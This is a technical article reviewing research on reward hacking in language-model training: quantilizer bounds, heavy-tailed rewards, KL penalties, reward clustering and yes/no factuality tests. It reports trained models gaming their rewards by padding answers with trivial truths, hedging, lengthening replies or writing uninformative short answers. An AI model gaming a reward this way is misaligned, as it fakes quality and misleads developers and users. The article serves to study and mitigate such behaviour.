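Jessica Taylor proved a bound of the same form in 2015 for AI agents that choose actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarizes the design in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as those a human would be likely to take, by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q, instead of taking the highest-ranked action. With q = 0.1, its expected harm is at most 10 times that of drawing from the base distribution.

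The reason is the same as for the filtered model. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) states as a lemma that a quantilizer chooses no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If each fake does 100 units of hidden damage and 2% of the base distribution's actions are fakes, damage under the base distribution averages 2 units per action, and under a quantilizer with q = 0.2 it averages at most 10.

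Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee under the same assumptions. A policy that makes some action t times as likely as in the base distribution could multiply the expected damage by t, because all the hidden damage might be in that action. Among policies that keep t at or below 1/q, the quantilizer gets the most utility. It raises the probability of the best-scoring actions as far as the limit allows and drops the others.

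A filtered model is a quantilizer with the accepted set in place of the top-ranked share. The developer of a quantilizer chooses that share, q, and the cutoff score then depends on the base distribution. A yes/no test instead fixes the accepted set, so the pass rate varies from prompt to prompt. If only 0.1% of outputs for a prompt pass, filtering can make an accepted fake 1,000 times as common as it was under the base distribution.

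The guarantee depends on whether hidden costs and benefits are limited. Carey assumes that the proxy may greatly overrate an action but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If hidden benefits can also be unlimited, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee, since a quantilizer could drop rare actions with huge benefits and keep those with huge costs. If hidden losses are limited but benefits aren't, either plain imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. Carey's assumption seems to fit texts that game a test reasonably well, because such texts are usually worth less than their reward suggests.

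Carey tested quantilizers in three simple environments, each with a proxy reward that differed from the true one. In one, a simulated hopping robot got the proxy reward for leaning forward and the true reward for staying up and moving forward. The reinforcement learning agents got high proxy rewards and low true ones, and the quantilizers beat them in all three environments. Compared with simple imitation of human play, the quantilizers did clearly better only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only environment where the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

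MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For text, this means it matters whether the test is applied to each reply or to the whole conversation. A test with a pass rate of one half can make a bad sequence of 20 replies up to 2^20 (about a million) times as common if it filters each reply separately, but at most twice as common if it accepts or rejects the whole conversation.

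### Scores with rare, very large errors

Unlike the scores discussed so far, those from many reward models have no set maximum, so the KL penalty can fail in another way. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a text and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

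Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's reward is heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any average reward you choose while staying as close to the base model in KL divergence as you like. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as when it shrinks like 1/x³. It is light-tailed if the chance shrinks at least exponentially fast, as with a normal distribution.

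The construction makes extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose the base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The new policy writes texts with a reward above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behaves like the base model. This raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.15. If the policy instead writes texts with a reward above 1,000,000 in one case in 100,000, the average is still about 15 higher than the base model's, but the KL falls to 0.0003. If those extreme rewards come from errors, the policy's texts are essentially no better than the base model's.

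With a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite for every β, so the formula for the ideal policy also fails and there is no best policy for training to approach.

Bounding the reward rules this out. If a test starts with a pass rate of 50%, a policy with a KL of 0.0003 cannot raise it beyond about 51.2%, because probability has to move from rejected texts to accepted ones, and no text has a reward so large that a tiny increase in its probability would greatly raise the average. A rating from 0 to 10 is also bounded, so catastrophic Goodhart is a reason to limit rewards, which a test does automatically, rather than a reason to use only two values. A bounded score can still concentrate the policy, as in the five-text example.

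The bound has to apply to each text's reward. Kwa and colleagues consider a variant that limits only the average reward, and find that it makes things worse. Once the average is near its ceiling, the policy gains most by reducing its KL divergence, which it can do most easily by relying on a few texts with extreme rewards. Limiting each reward also has a drawback if the large values are real. Clipping a trading agent's rewards, for example, would give it no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

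A test made by cutting a heavy-tailed score at a very high value has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of texts above the cutoff returns to the base model's average as the cutoff rises, because almost every text that passes does so through a large error. The bound on fakes allows this, since A₁ goes to 0 as the cutoff rises and 1/A₁ therefore grows without limit.

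If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the ideal policy's true value grows without limit as β falls. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is unbiased at every level of quality, but only texts of middling quality have any error. The highest scores then go to middling texts with errors that raise their scores, and selecting for ever higher scores brings the average quality of the selected texts back to zero.

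They also tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The rewards looked light-tailed in most of the tests, including one on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, although the larger model's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme rewards found none that would raise the average reward much at a low KL divergence. If a model produced the best of these texts 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely for these two reward models, but the sample is small and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

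Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure of distance that penalizes a policy more for making very rare texts common. For a broad class of reward tails, this limits the average reward a policy can reach at a fixed distance. The policy can still exploit errors up to that limit.

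### Where the guarantee stops

The bound of ε/A₁ holds for the filtered model and the ideal policies that lead to it, but not automatically for a network trained on the same test. A reader's comment on *when to use quantilization*, a post about Taylor's design, shows how easily the two can be confused. It compares quantilization to paying teachers on a pass/fail basis, so that good teachers who expect to pass have no reason to teach to the test. A reply points out that choosing at random from teachers who already pass is different. If teachers adapt to the test, we have no reason to expect a limit on how far they exploit it.

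Without a KL penalty, every policy that always passes the test gets the same reward. The filtered model and a policy that writes only fakes both get 1.0, so the objective doesn't favour one over the other.

When the KL penalty is very small, the filtered model scores only slightly higher than a policy that writes only fakes. In the example with 2% fakes and a 20% pass rate, the filtered model has a KL divergence of ln 5, or 1.61, from the base model. A policy that writes only fakes, in their original proportions, has a divergence of ln 50, or 3.91. At β = 0.1 the objective is 0.84 for the filtered model and 0.61 for the fakes, but at β = 0.001 it is 0.998 and 0.996. At the smaller β, a policy that has the base model's proportions and passes 99.5% of the time would score lower than one that writes only fakes and always passes.

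This matters because a network may be unable to represent the filtered model, which requires coordinating choices across the whole text. In Dymetman's example, which uses the same five texts, one policy is close to the filtered model and passes 93% of the time. Another passes 98% of the time but writes text 3 in 88% of cases, compared with 36% in the filtered model. Below a β of about 0.06, the second policy is better under the objective. If text 3 were a fake, this policy would write it nearly five times as often as the base model does, whereas the filtered model could at most double its probability. Favoring a higher pass rate in this way can also make a model's outputs less varied in practice.

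Even without a KL penalty, a model may stay near the base model during training, because it starts there and learns from its own texts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that training on a yes/no reward converges to the policy closest to the base model among those that always pass, assuming an idealised training process and a convex set of possible policies. They also trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a yes/no reward and no KL penalty. The model's results on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, whereas fine-tuning on fixed example answers lowered them considerably. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the smaller loss of old abilities to training on the model's own outputs rather than to the KL penalty.

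This tendency isn't exact. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small image classifier on a task where many output distributions were equally correct. Fine-tuning it directly on the closest correct distribution preserved more of its earlier ability than reinforcement learning did. Shang and colleagues' simplified model of training is another reason for caution. In the five-text example, text 2 would start with a push of 0.11 and text 1 with 0.05, because the base model writes text 2 more often. Text 2 would then become steadily more common relative to text 1, even though both pass. The experiments in *RL's Razor* measured forgetting rather than the share of fakes among accepted answers, so they only indirectly support expecting the bound to hold without a penalty.

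## How small differences in a score are exploited, and what rounding removes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a learned score diverges from real quality during training. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. When they trained a language model on a proxy's score, that score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), showed that a learned reward can be accurate on nearly all ordinary texts and still lead a model to fill its output with an irrelevant pattern. Later work estimated how far a developer can safely optimise a score, and tried limiting the reward for very high scores. In 2026 Viswanathan and colleagues pointed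 to a cause that earlier studies had not isolated. A reward model can rank good answers above bad ones and still do harm, because it also gives different scores to equally good answers.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. For reinforcement learning the curve is

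R(d) = d · (g − h · log d)

where g sets the early gain and h sets how soon the gain turns into a loss. With g = 1 and h = 0.4 (invented values), the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20, and is back where it started at about 148. Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and so did more preference data, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, but this result may depend on the training settings.

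Random error alone would not produce this curve. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would rise by a fixed share of the proxy's gain:

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

When the noise has a third of the true score's variance, that share is three quarters, so the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. It did fall, so the errors must have had some other distribution or depended on features of the text that training could exploit.

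Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preference pairs. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 11%. K can grow in step with log M, but increasing it further risks overoptimisation. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

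Both gold models give almost every answer a different score, so neither study can show how much of the damage comes from giving different scores to answers that should tie.

### Large errors and small gaps

Rounding a score does not remove large, confident errors. Pang and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise valid Sudoku grids and deliberately mislabelled 0.05% of its training examples, all invalid grids ending in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-out examples, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried. They then trained a generator using the classifier's probability as the reward. Soon about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and its average reward rose above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of its grids were valid, compared with 74.7% for a generator trained to imitate the positive examples. Rounding the probability to 0 or 1 at a cutoff of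 0.5 would not have helped, because the classifier already scored the invalid grids above 0.5.

This can also happen without planted errors. In Chinese-to-English translation, annotators marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free, and a model trained on those labels put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations.

Small score gaps between good answers can affect training as much as large ones. Suppose a reward model scores four equally good answers 8.00, 8.01, 8.02 and 8.03. Their group-relative advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), which presents a method for training image generators, calls this an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it. If the scores are rounded to whole numbers, all four answers get 8 and there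 is no update.

A developer can also leave out the division. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a version of the advantage that only subtracts the mean, which in this example would give values between −0.015 and +0.015. The updates are much weaker but still go in the same direction. With a weak KL penalty, small gaps in score also become large differences in probability under the ideal policy.

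If the gaps in score were random, their effects on training would mostly cancel out over many prompts. Gaps that follow some feature of the text do harm because the model can learn that feature. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same task in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI calls the rewards for creature metaphors "particularly high" but gives no sizes, so it is unclear whether rounding would have removed the preference.

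### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately. Let u(y) be the true quality of an answer, which they assume is a whole number, so that many answers can be equally good. For two answers a and b to the same prompt,

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b))

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b))

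where ε is a tolerance, and smaller gaps count as ties. They call low specificity oversensitivity. Most benchmarks for reward models measure only discriminative ability, because they assume that one answer is always better than the others.

Their Wimbledon prompt has six right answers and two wrong ones, which makes 12 pairs of a right and a wrong name. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 scored the right name higher in 10 of these pairs, a discriminative ability of 83.3%, but its specificity was only 25%. Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, yet Hsieh's name scored −8.2 and Strýcová's −1.7.

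A reward model can even have perfect discriminative ability and still be oversensitive. Suppose that

r(y) = s · u(y) + e(y)

where s is the distance between neighbouring quality levels and the error e is always smaller than s/2. Take s = 10 and two levels, 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. Wrong answers then score between −5 and 5, and right answers between 5 and 15. Every right answer beats every wrong one, but two right answers can be almost 10 points apart.

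A tolerance only partly fixes this. If the errors are spread evenly over their range and ε is measured in units of s, discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Raising ε creates more deserved ties but hides more real differences. The average of the two measures peaks at 5/6, when ε = 2/3, whereas a single cut at a score of 5 makes both measures equal to 1.

A cut at 10, by contrast, would fail half of the right answers. It would then distinguish right from wrong in only half of the pairs, and in half of the pairs where both answers are right, it would pass one and fail the other.

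### Reward clustering

In practice nobody knows where the quality levels lie. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them afresh for each group of answers to a prompt, using a method they call reward clustering:

1. The reward model scores each answer four times, each time with a random 2% of its internal signals switched off. The spread of these scores gives a standard deviation σ, a rough measure of how uncertain the score is.
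2. For each pair of answers, a program computes the probability that their scores really differ by less than a chosen amount Δ.
3. The program merges answers into clusters, but only if that probability is above a threshold p* for every pair in the cluster.
4. It ranks the clusters by average score and uses the rank as the reward for every answer in the cluster.

The second step treats the difference between two scores as normally distributed. If m is the measured difference and w = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), then

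P(difference smaller than Δ) = Φ((Δ − m)/w) − Φ((−Δ − m)/w)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Skywork V1 they used Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8, after trying values on 13 handwritten prompts.

If the scores of seven of the Wimbledon names each have a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure), the method sorts the names into two clusters. Djokovic and Hsieh are 6.9 points apart, which gives a probability of 0.86, so they can share a cluster. Djokovic and Juan Sebastián Cabal, who won the men's doubles with Farah, are 14.1 points apart, which gives 0.07. The upper cluster contains Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh, and the lower one contains Cabal, Farah and both wrong names. Clustering removes the false differences among the top three, and Farah no longer scores below Jack Sock. But Cabal loses a deserved lead over Sock, and the two right answers in the lower cluster now get the same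 reward as the two wrong ones.

An answer's cluster also depends on the other answers in its group. The same answer can be in the top cluster if the others are weak and in the bottom cluster if they are strong, so this kind of rounding doesn't produce a fixed set of accepted answers.

### What clustering changed

RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, has a "Ties" section of prompts that can have several right answers. Viswanathan and colleagues compared raw scores, clustered scores, and a yes/no split at the median. Each cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity, in percent, with a tolerance of a tenth of the normalised score range.

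| Reward model | Raw | Split at the median | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

The median split, which has only two values like a yes/no test, lost about 30% of every reward model's discriminative ability. A median puts half of the answers on each side regardless of how many are right. In a group of ten, three wrong answers pass if only two are right, and three right answers fail if eight are right. On the average of the two measures, the median split did worse than the raw scores and clustering did better. The gain from clustering therefore comes from well-placed steps.

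Clustering also lowered accuracy on the benchmark's own measure, which requires every right answer to score above every wrong one. Skywork V1 fell from 99.0% to 74.5%, and GRM from 83.3% to 35.3%.

To see what happens in training, they planted a false preference in a reward model. Most of its training pairs contrasted an answer that followed the instructions with one that didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". With 20% of such pairs, training on the raw score first improved instruction following and then damaged it as the model hedged increasingly often. One answer to a riddle repeated "possibly" in phrase after phrase. With clustered rewards, the model hedged less and kept its performance on the task. With 10%, training on the raw score did less damage. Clipping extreme scores worked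 well at 10% but failed badly at 20%.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with the four reward models in the table, at two strengths of KL penalty, and tested it on three benchmarks. Clustering was better in 10 of the 24 comparisons and not significantly different in the other 14. Training with clustering took about 15% longer.

"Significantly" here means by more than one standard deviation over three runs. This is a lenient test for an improvement, and it can also hide a serious failure. In one comparison with Skywork V2, the average on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 51.6 to 33.4 with clustering. One run had collapsed, which made the spread so wide that the drop counted as no difference.

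Clustering raised MATH results most where training on the raw score had lowered them most. With ArmoRM and the weaker penalty, it raised the result from 19.1 to 38.0, still below the 47.2 the model scored before any of this training. With Skywork V1, it added only about a point. On this benchmark, clustering seems to protect against a bad reward model more than it improves results with a good one.

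### Discrete rewards for empathetic dialogue

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared graded and yes/no versions of the same reward for a companionship chatbot. They fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model, on preferences about empathetic replies, and it picked the preferred reply in 98% of test pairs. But when they trained the chatbot on WorldPM's raw score, its replies grew until they hit the length limit. The preferred replies in WorldPM's training data had usually been longer, and it had learned to score long replies too highly.

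With the raw score, the problem began after about 3,000 samples. Using the probability that a reply beats a fixed reference answer delayed it to about 4,000. Rounding that probability to yes or no delayed it further, although this result is shown only as a curve, without exact numbers. The reward model and the reference answers stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that the number of values a score can take matters.

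Even so, rounding only postponed the hacking. If length alone can make a poor reply win, the model can still learn to pad its replies. The same project had a yes/no reward for sounding human. One version of its judge was about 91% accurate on test data but was given only the reply, not the conversation. Training on its verdicts taught the model to write natural-sounding replies without regard to logical consistency.

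### Ceilings and flattened scores

A developer can also keep the score graded but limit the reward for very high scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In several versions of the training, answers began to get worse once the average score passed about 6, even though the score kept rising. Capping the reward at 5 reduced the problem. All texts that score above 5 then get the same reward, so the reward works like a yes/no test that gives partial credit to texts that fail.

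Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), has no sharp cap. It compares a text's score r with the score r_ref of a reference answer:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

PAR's reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the text to the reference. If the text scores 0, 2, 4 or 6 points above the reference, the reward is 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 or 0.998. Raising the lead from 0 to 2 points adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. PAR keeps the order of all texts, so it creates no ties, but increasing an already high score adds very little reward.

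After one pass through the training data, the PAR model had a length-adjusted win rate of 70.8% against the starting model, as judged by another language model, while plain PPO had fallen to 0.1%. But when Fu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint from each run, PAR reached 69.4% and plain PPO 70.5%. PAR therefore gives a developer much more time to stop training, but doesn't make the best model better.

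They saw no reward hacking with GRPO, which has no critic. Part of the benefit of bounded rewards may therefore be specific to PPO, where very large rewards make the critic harder to train.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead stop pushing a score up once it reaches a set point. They combined several reward models, each measuring one aspect of quality, and found that each was a useful guide only up to a certain score. That point moved when the reward models were correlated. Their method therefore gives each reward model its own Lagrange multiplier, which keeps its score within the useful range.

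*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which tested the method with one reward model, found the set point by first training without a KL penalty and comparing the results with a gold model. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a way to search for the set points within a single run. Either way, the limit applies to an average, unlike a cap on each text's reward.

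### When fine differences are real

The case for rounding assumes that quality comes in steps. If every answer is a little better or worse than every other, no two deserve a tie and specificity has nothing to measure. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that people can perceive only a limited number of differences. This is convincing when the answer is the name of a Wimbledon champion, but less so when it is an essay. Even when the final answer is simply right or wrong, the reasoning behind it may also deserve reward. *PAPO* (2026) points out that a yes/no reward gives a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess the same advantage.

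Rounding also loses information when the scores of good and bad answers overlap. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the average right answer scores two standard deviations above the average wrong one. By the formulas of Viswanathan and colleagues, the raw score then ranks a right answer above a wrong one 92% of the time, while rounding at the best single cutoff does so 71% of the time. Most of the loss comes from ties. Rounding puts the wrong answer ahead in 2.5% of pairs, compared with 8% for the raw score, so it gives less guidance but also misleads less often.

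Small differences in score can add up to a useful training signal. If one answer is better by a fifth of the standard deviation of the scoring error, the raw score ranks the two correctly about 56% of the time. This is nearly useless for one pair, but training uses many thousands of pairs, and on average they push the model in the right direction. Rounding would usually turn such a pair into a tie. A slight preference for hedging adds up in the same way, and the size of a gap doesn't show whether quality or something else produced it.

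Using only two reward values doesn't in itself make training steadier. Fu and colleagues prove that replacing PAR's graded reward with a random yes or no that has the same average leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates noisier. The proof doesn't cover a fixed cutoff, which also changes the average. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own empathy judge, rewarding only the right verdict soon stopped helping and then made the judge worse on held-out data. Multiplying that reward by a grade from 0 to 1 for the judge's reasoning gave steady improvement.

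Viswanathan and colleagues concede that rounding may slow learning and so lower the best performance a model reaches. Identical rewards can also leave a model with no signal to learn from. *PAPO* reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained with yes/no rewards, the share of answers affected rose from about 40% to 69% as accuracy levelled off.

Before training, a developer can check whether small score differences reflect real differences in quality by asking people to compare answers with similar scores. If people choose the higher-scoring answer only about half the time, rounding loses little. If they choose it clearly more often, the small differences contain information the model could learn from.

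## A test and a score compared on factual accuracy

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement in generated text. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared three ways of training the same models to hallucinate less: their yes/no test, a graded score for factual support, and a judge's overall rating. The test reduced hallucinations most and harmed other qualities of the answers least. But the test and the graded score differ in other ways besides yes/no versus graded, and later work has only partly supported the result.

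### Three rewards for an accurate answer

The test is called Binary RAR, for retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, Chen, Asai and colleagues took prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, kept those that asked for checkable facts, and stored up to ten web pages for each. During training, a keyword search picks eight passages from these pages, and the verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against them. An answer fails only if it contradicts the passages, so the test doesn't penalize omissions.

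The continuous score is VeriScore. A language model splits the answer into single claims, searches for evidence on each, and labels each claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The reward is the share of claims labeled supported, so an inconclusive claim lowers it as much as a contradicted one.

The two rewards can rank answers in opposite orders. An answer with 19 supported claims and one contradicted claim gets 0.95 from VeriScore and 0 from the test. An answer with six supported claims and four true ones that the search results don't cover gets 0.6 from VeriScore and 1 from the test.

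The third reward was a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1.

### What each reward changed

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They measured hallucination on two sets of long answers (biographies and descriptions of other real-world subjects) and two sets of short questions, PopQA and GPQA. They also ran ten general benchmarks. These included the same short questions, with "I don't know" not allowed as an answer, and AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to everyday requests with another model's.

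| Model and reward | Long answers: claims without support | Short questions: wrong answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| 8B, judge's rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| 8B, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| 4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
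| 4B, VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| 4B, Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

For long answers from the 8B model, the test was only about three points better than VeriScore on accuracy. The difference in quality was larger, as AlpacaEval scores fell 12.5 points with VeriScore and 0.8 with the test. With the 4B model, the test had a clearer lead on accuracy, while VeriScore reduced quality less. AlpacaEval and one other chat benchmark accounted for over 80% of the 8B model's total loss with VeriScore across the ten benchmarks, while mathematics and coding scores barely changed.

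The 8B model trained with the test made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0. The number of correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6, while the number of other claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. The model had therefore learned to leave out mostly the claims it was likely to get wrong.

The evaluation of long answers should have favoured VeriScore, because it used the same prompts for extracting and checking claims as VeriScore did in training. But Chen, Asai and colleagues usually trained for 2,000 steps and stopped training with VeriScore at 1,000, because the model's general benchmark results were getting worse. More steps might have further reduced both its hallucinations and its quality.

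### How models exploited the score and the test

VeriScore rewards padding. If six of an answer's ten claims have support, adding ten true but trivial statements raises its score from 0.6 to 0.8. Under the test, an answer that contains a contradiction still fails after padding, and an answer that already passes gains nothing from it. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that training on VeriScore led the model to add true but irrelevant statements and to replace details with general remarks that are hard to get wrong.

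Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, give an extreme example. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", their model answered that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on several versions of VeriScore:

| Reward | Claims with support | Answers a judge preferred to the base model's |
|---|---|---|
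| Before training | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Share of supported claims | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus a bonus for more supported claims | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| The share, plus a bonus for beating the base model's answer | 68.1% | 54.4% |

The last reward prevented the loss of quality but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. A graded score can therefore work well if another part of the reward covers relevance. Here that part was itself a yes/no verdict from a judge that compared the answer with the base model's.

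The test favours short answers. Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then passes 77% of the time, and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time, although the expected share of correct claims is 95% for both. If the base model wrote the two lengths equally often, the filtered model would write the short one 78% of the time.

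With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which passed the test but did badly on AlpacaEval. At β = 0.003, the answers stayed informative. The formula for the ideal policy can't explain this difference, because at both values that policy is practically the same as the filtered model.

A network that can only approximate the ideal policy might still behave very differently at the two values of β. Suppose, using invented figures, that it can write either full answers that pass 95% of the time, at a KL divergence of 2, or one-line answers that always pass, at a divergence of 30. At a β of 0.001, the one-line answers have the higher objective, 0.970 against 0.948. At 0.003, the full answers do, 0.944 against 0.910. A developer who adopts the test therefore also has to find a suitable β.

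### What made the test work better

Unlike VeriScore, Binary RAR takes one of two values, judges the answer as a whole, and checks for contradictions instead of support. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three rewards that share only some of these features.

| Reward | Unit judged | Looks for | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Each claim | Support | Share of claims | Quality fell |
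| VeriScore cut at 0.5 | Each claim | Support | Two | Quality still fell |
| Share of claims without a contradiction | Each claim | Contradictions | Share of claims | True but less relevant statements; quality fell |
| Factual rating by the same verifier | Whole answer | Contradictions | 0 to 10 | Model exploited the verifier's preferences in style |
| Binary RAR | Whole answer | Contradictions | Two | Quality nearly unchanged |

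Restricting the score to two values was not enough by itself, and neither was checking for contradictions. The 0.5 cutoff still rewards padding. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 10 fails, but adding three trivial truths brings it to 7 out of 13, and it passes. A cutoff of 1 would make padding useless, since a single unsupported claim would fail the answer. None of the three variants uses a cutoff of 1, so the experiment can't separate the effect of judging the whole answer from the effect of requiring it to be free of errors.

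Of the alternatives to the yes/no test, the factual rating comes closest to changing only the number of possible values. It used the same verifier and evidence as the test, and its instructions listed the same kinds of error. But they also told the verifier to give 8 to 10 when it was very confident that the answer had no error. Two error-free answers could therefore get different ratings, and the model could raise its rating by writing in a style that the verifier rated higher. Reward models create the same problem when they score equally good answers differently. This ablation is decent evidence that having only two values helped, at least with this verifier.

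### Other tests of the same idea

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, directly compared a yes/no test with a continuous score. The test accepted an answer only if every claim had support, and the score was the share of claims that had support. The score did slightly better when they counted correct claims, and its advantage was smaller when they counted fully correct answers. They considered the difference too small to discuss in the main text.

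Wang and colleagues' test also made answers much shorter. In biographies by Qwen3-4B, the number of claims fell from 16.6 to 5.2, and the share of correct ones rose from 29% to 52%. The number of correct claims per biography therefore fell from about 4.8 to 2.7, whereas Binary RAR kept almost all correct claims. Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their test rejected true claims that the evidence didn't cover. Either choice could explain the loss. Adding a reward for making as many claims as the base model made the answers longer but less accurate.

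The same group tried an all-or-nothing test again in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), this time with a checklist of the points that a good answer to each question should cover. Training Qwen3-4B on the test alone didn't protect its other abilities. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but coverage of the checklist fell from 46% to 33% and the win rate in creative writing fell from 21% to 11%. Training on a weighted sum of the test, the checklist and a comparison with the base model's answer raised all three measures, although the share of fully supported answers reached only 27%.

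*Only Say What You Know* retrained five models separately with Binary RAR and with VeriScore plus terms for detail and relevance. The two rewards' average results on five benchmarks, which combined accuracy with the number of supported claims, differed by at most 0.7 points for every model. For Qwen3-8B, neither reward changed the average by more than half a point. Its share of supported claims in biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6% with Binary RAR, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.8% to 54.2%. These runs were baselines for another method and may have had less tuning. The benchmarks don't measure relevance, so they can't show whether Binary RAR still prevents padding. Even so, the original gain in accuracy seems to depend on the training setup.

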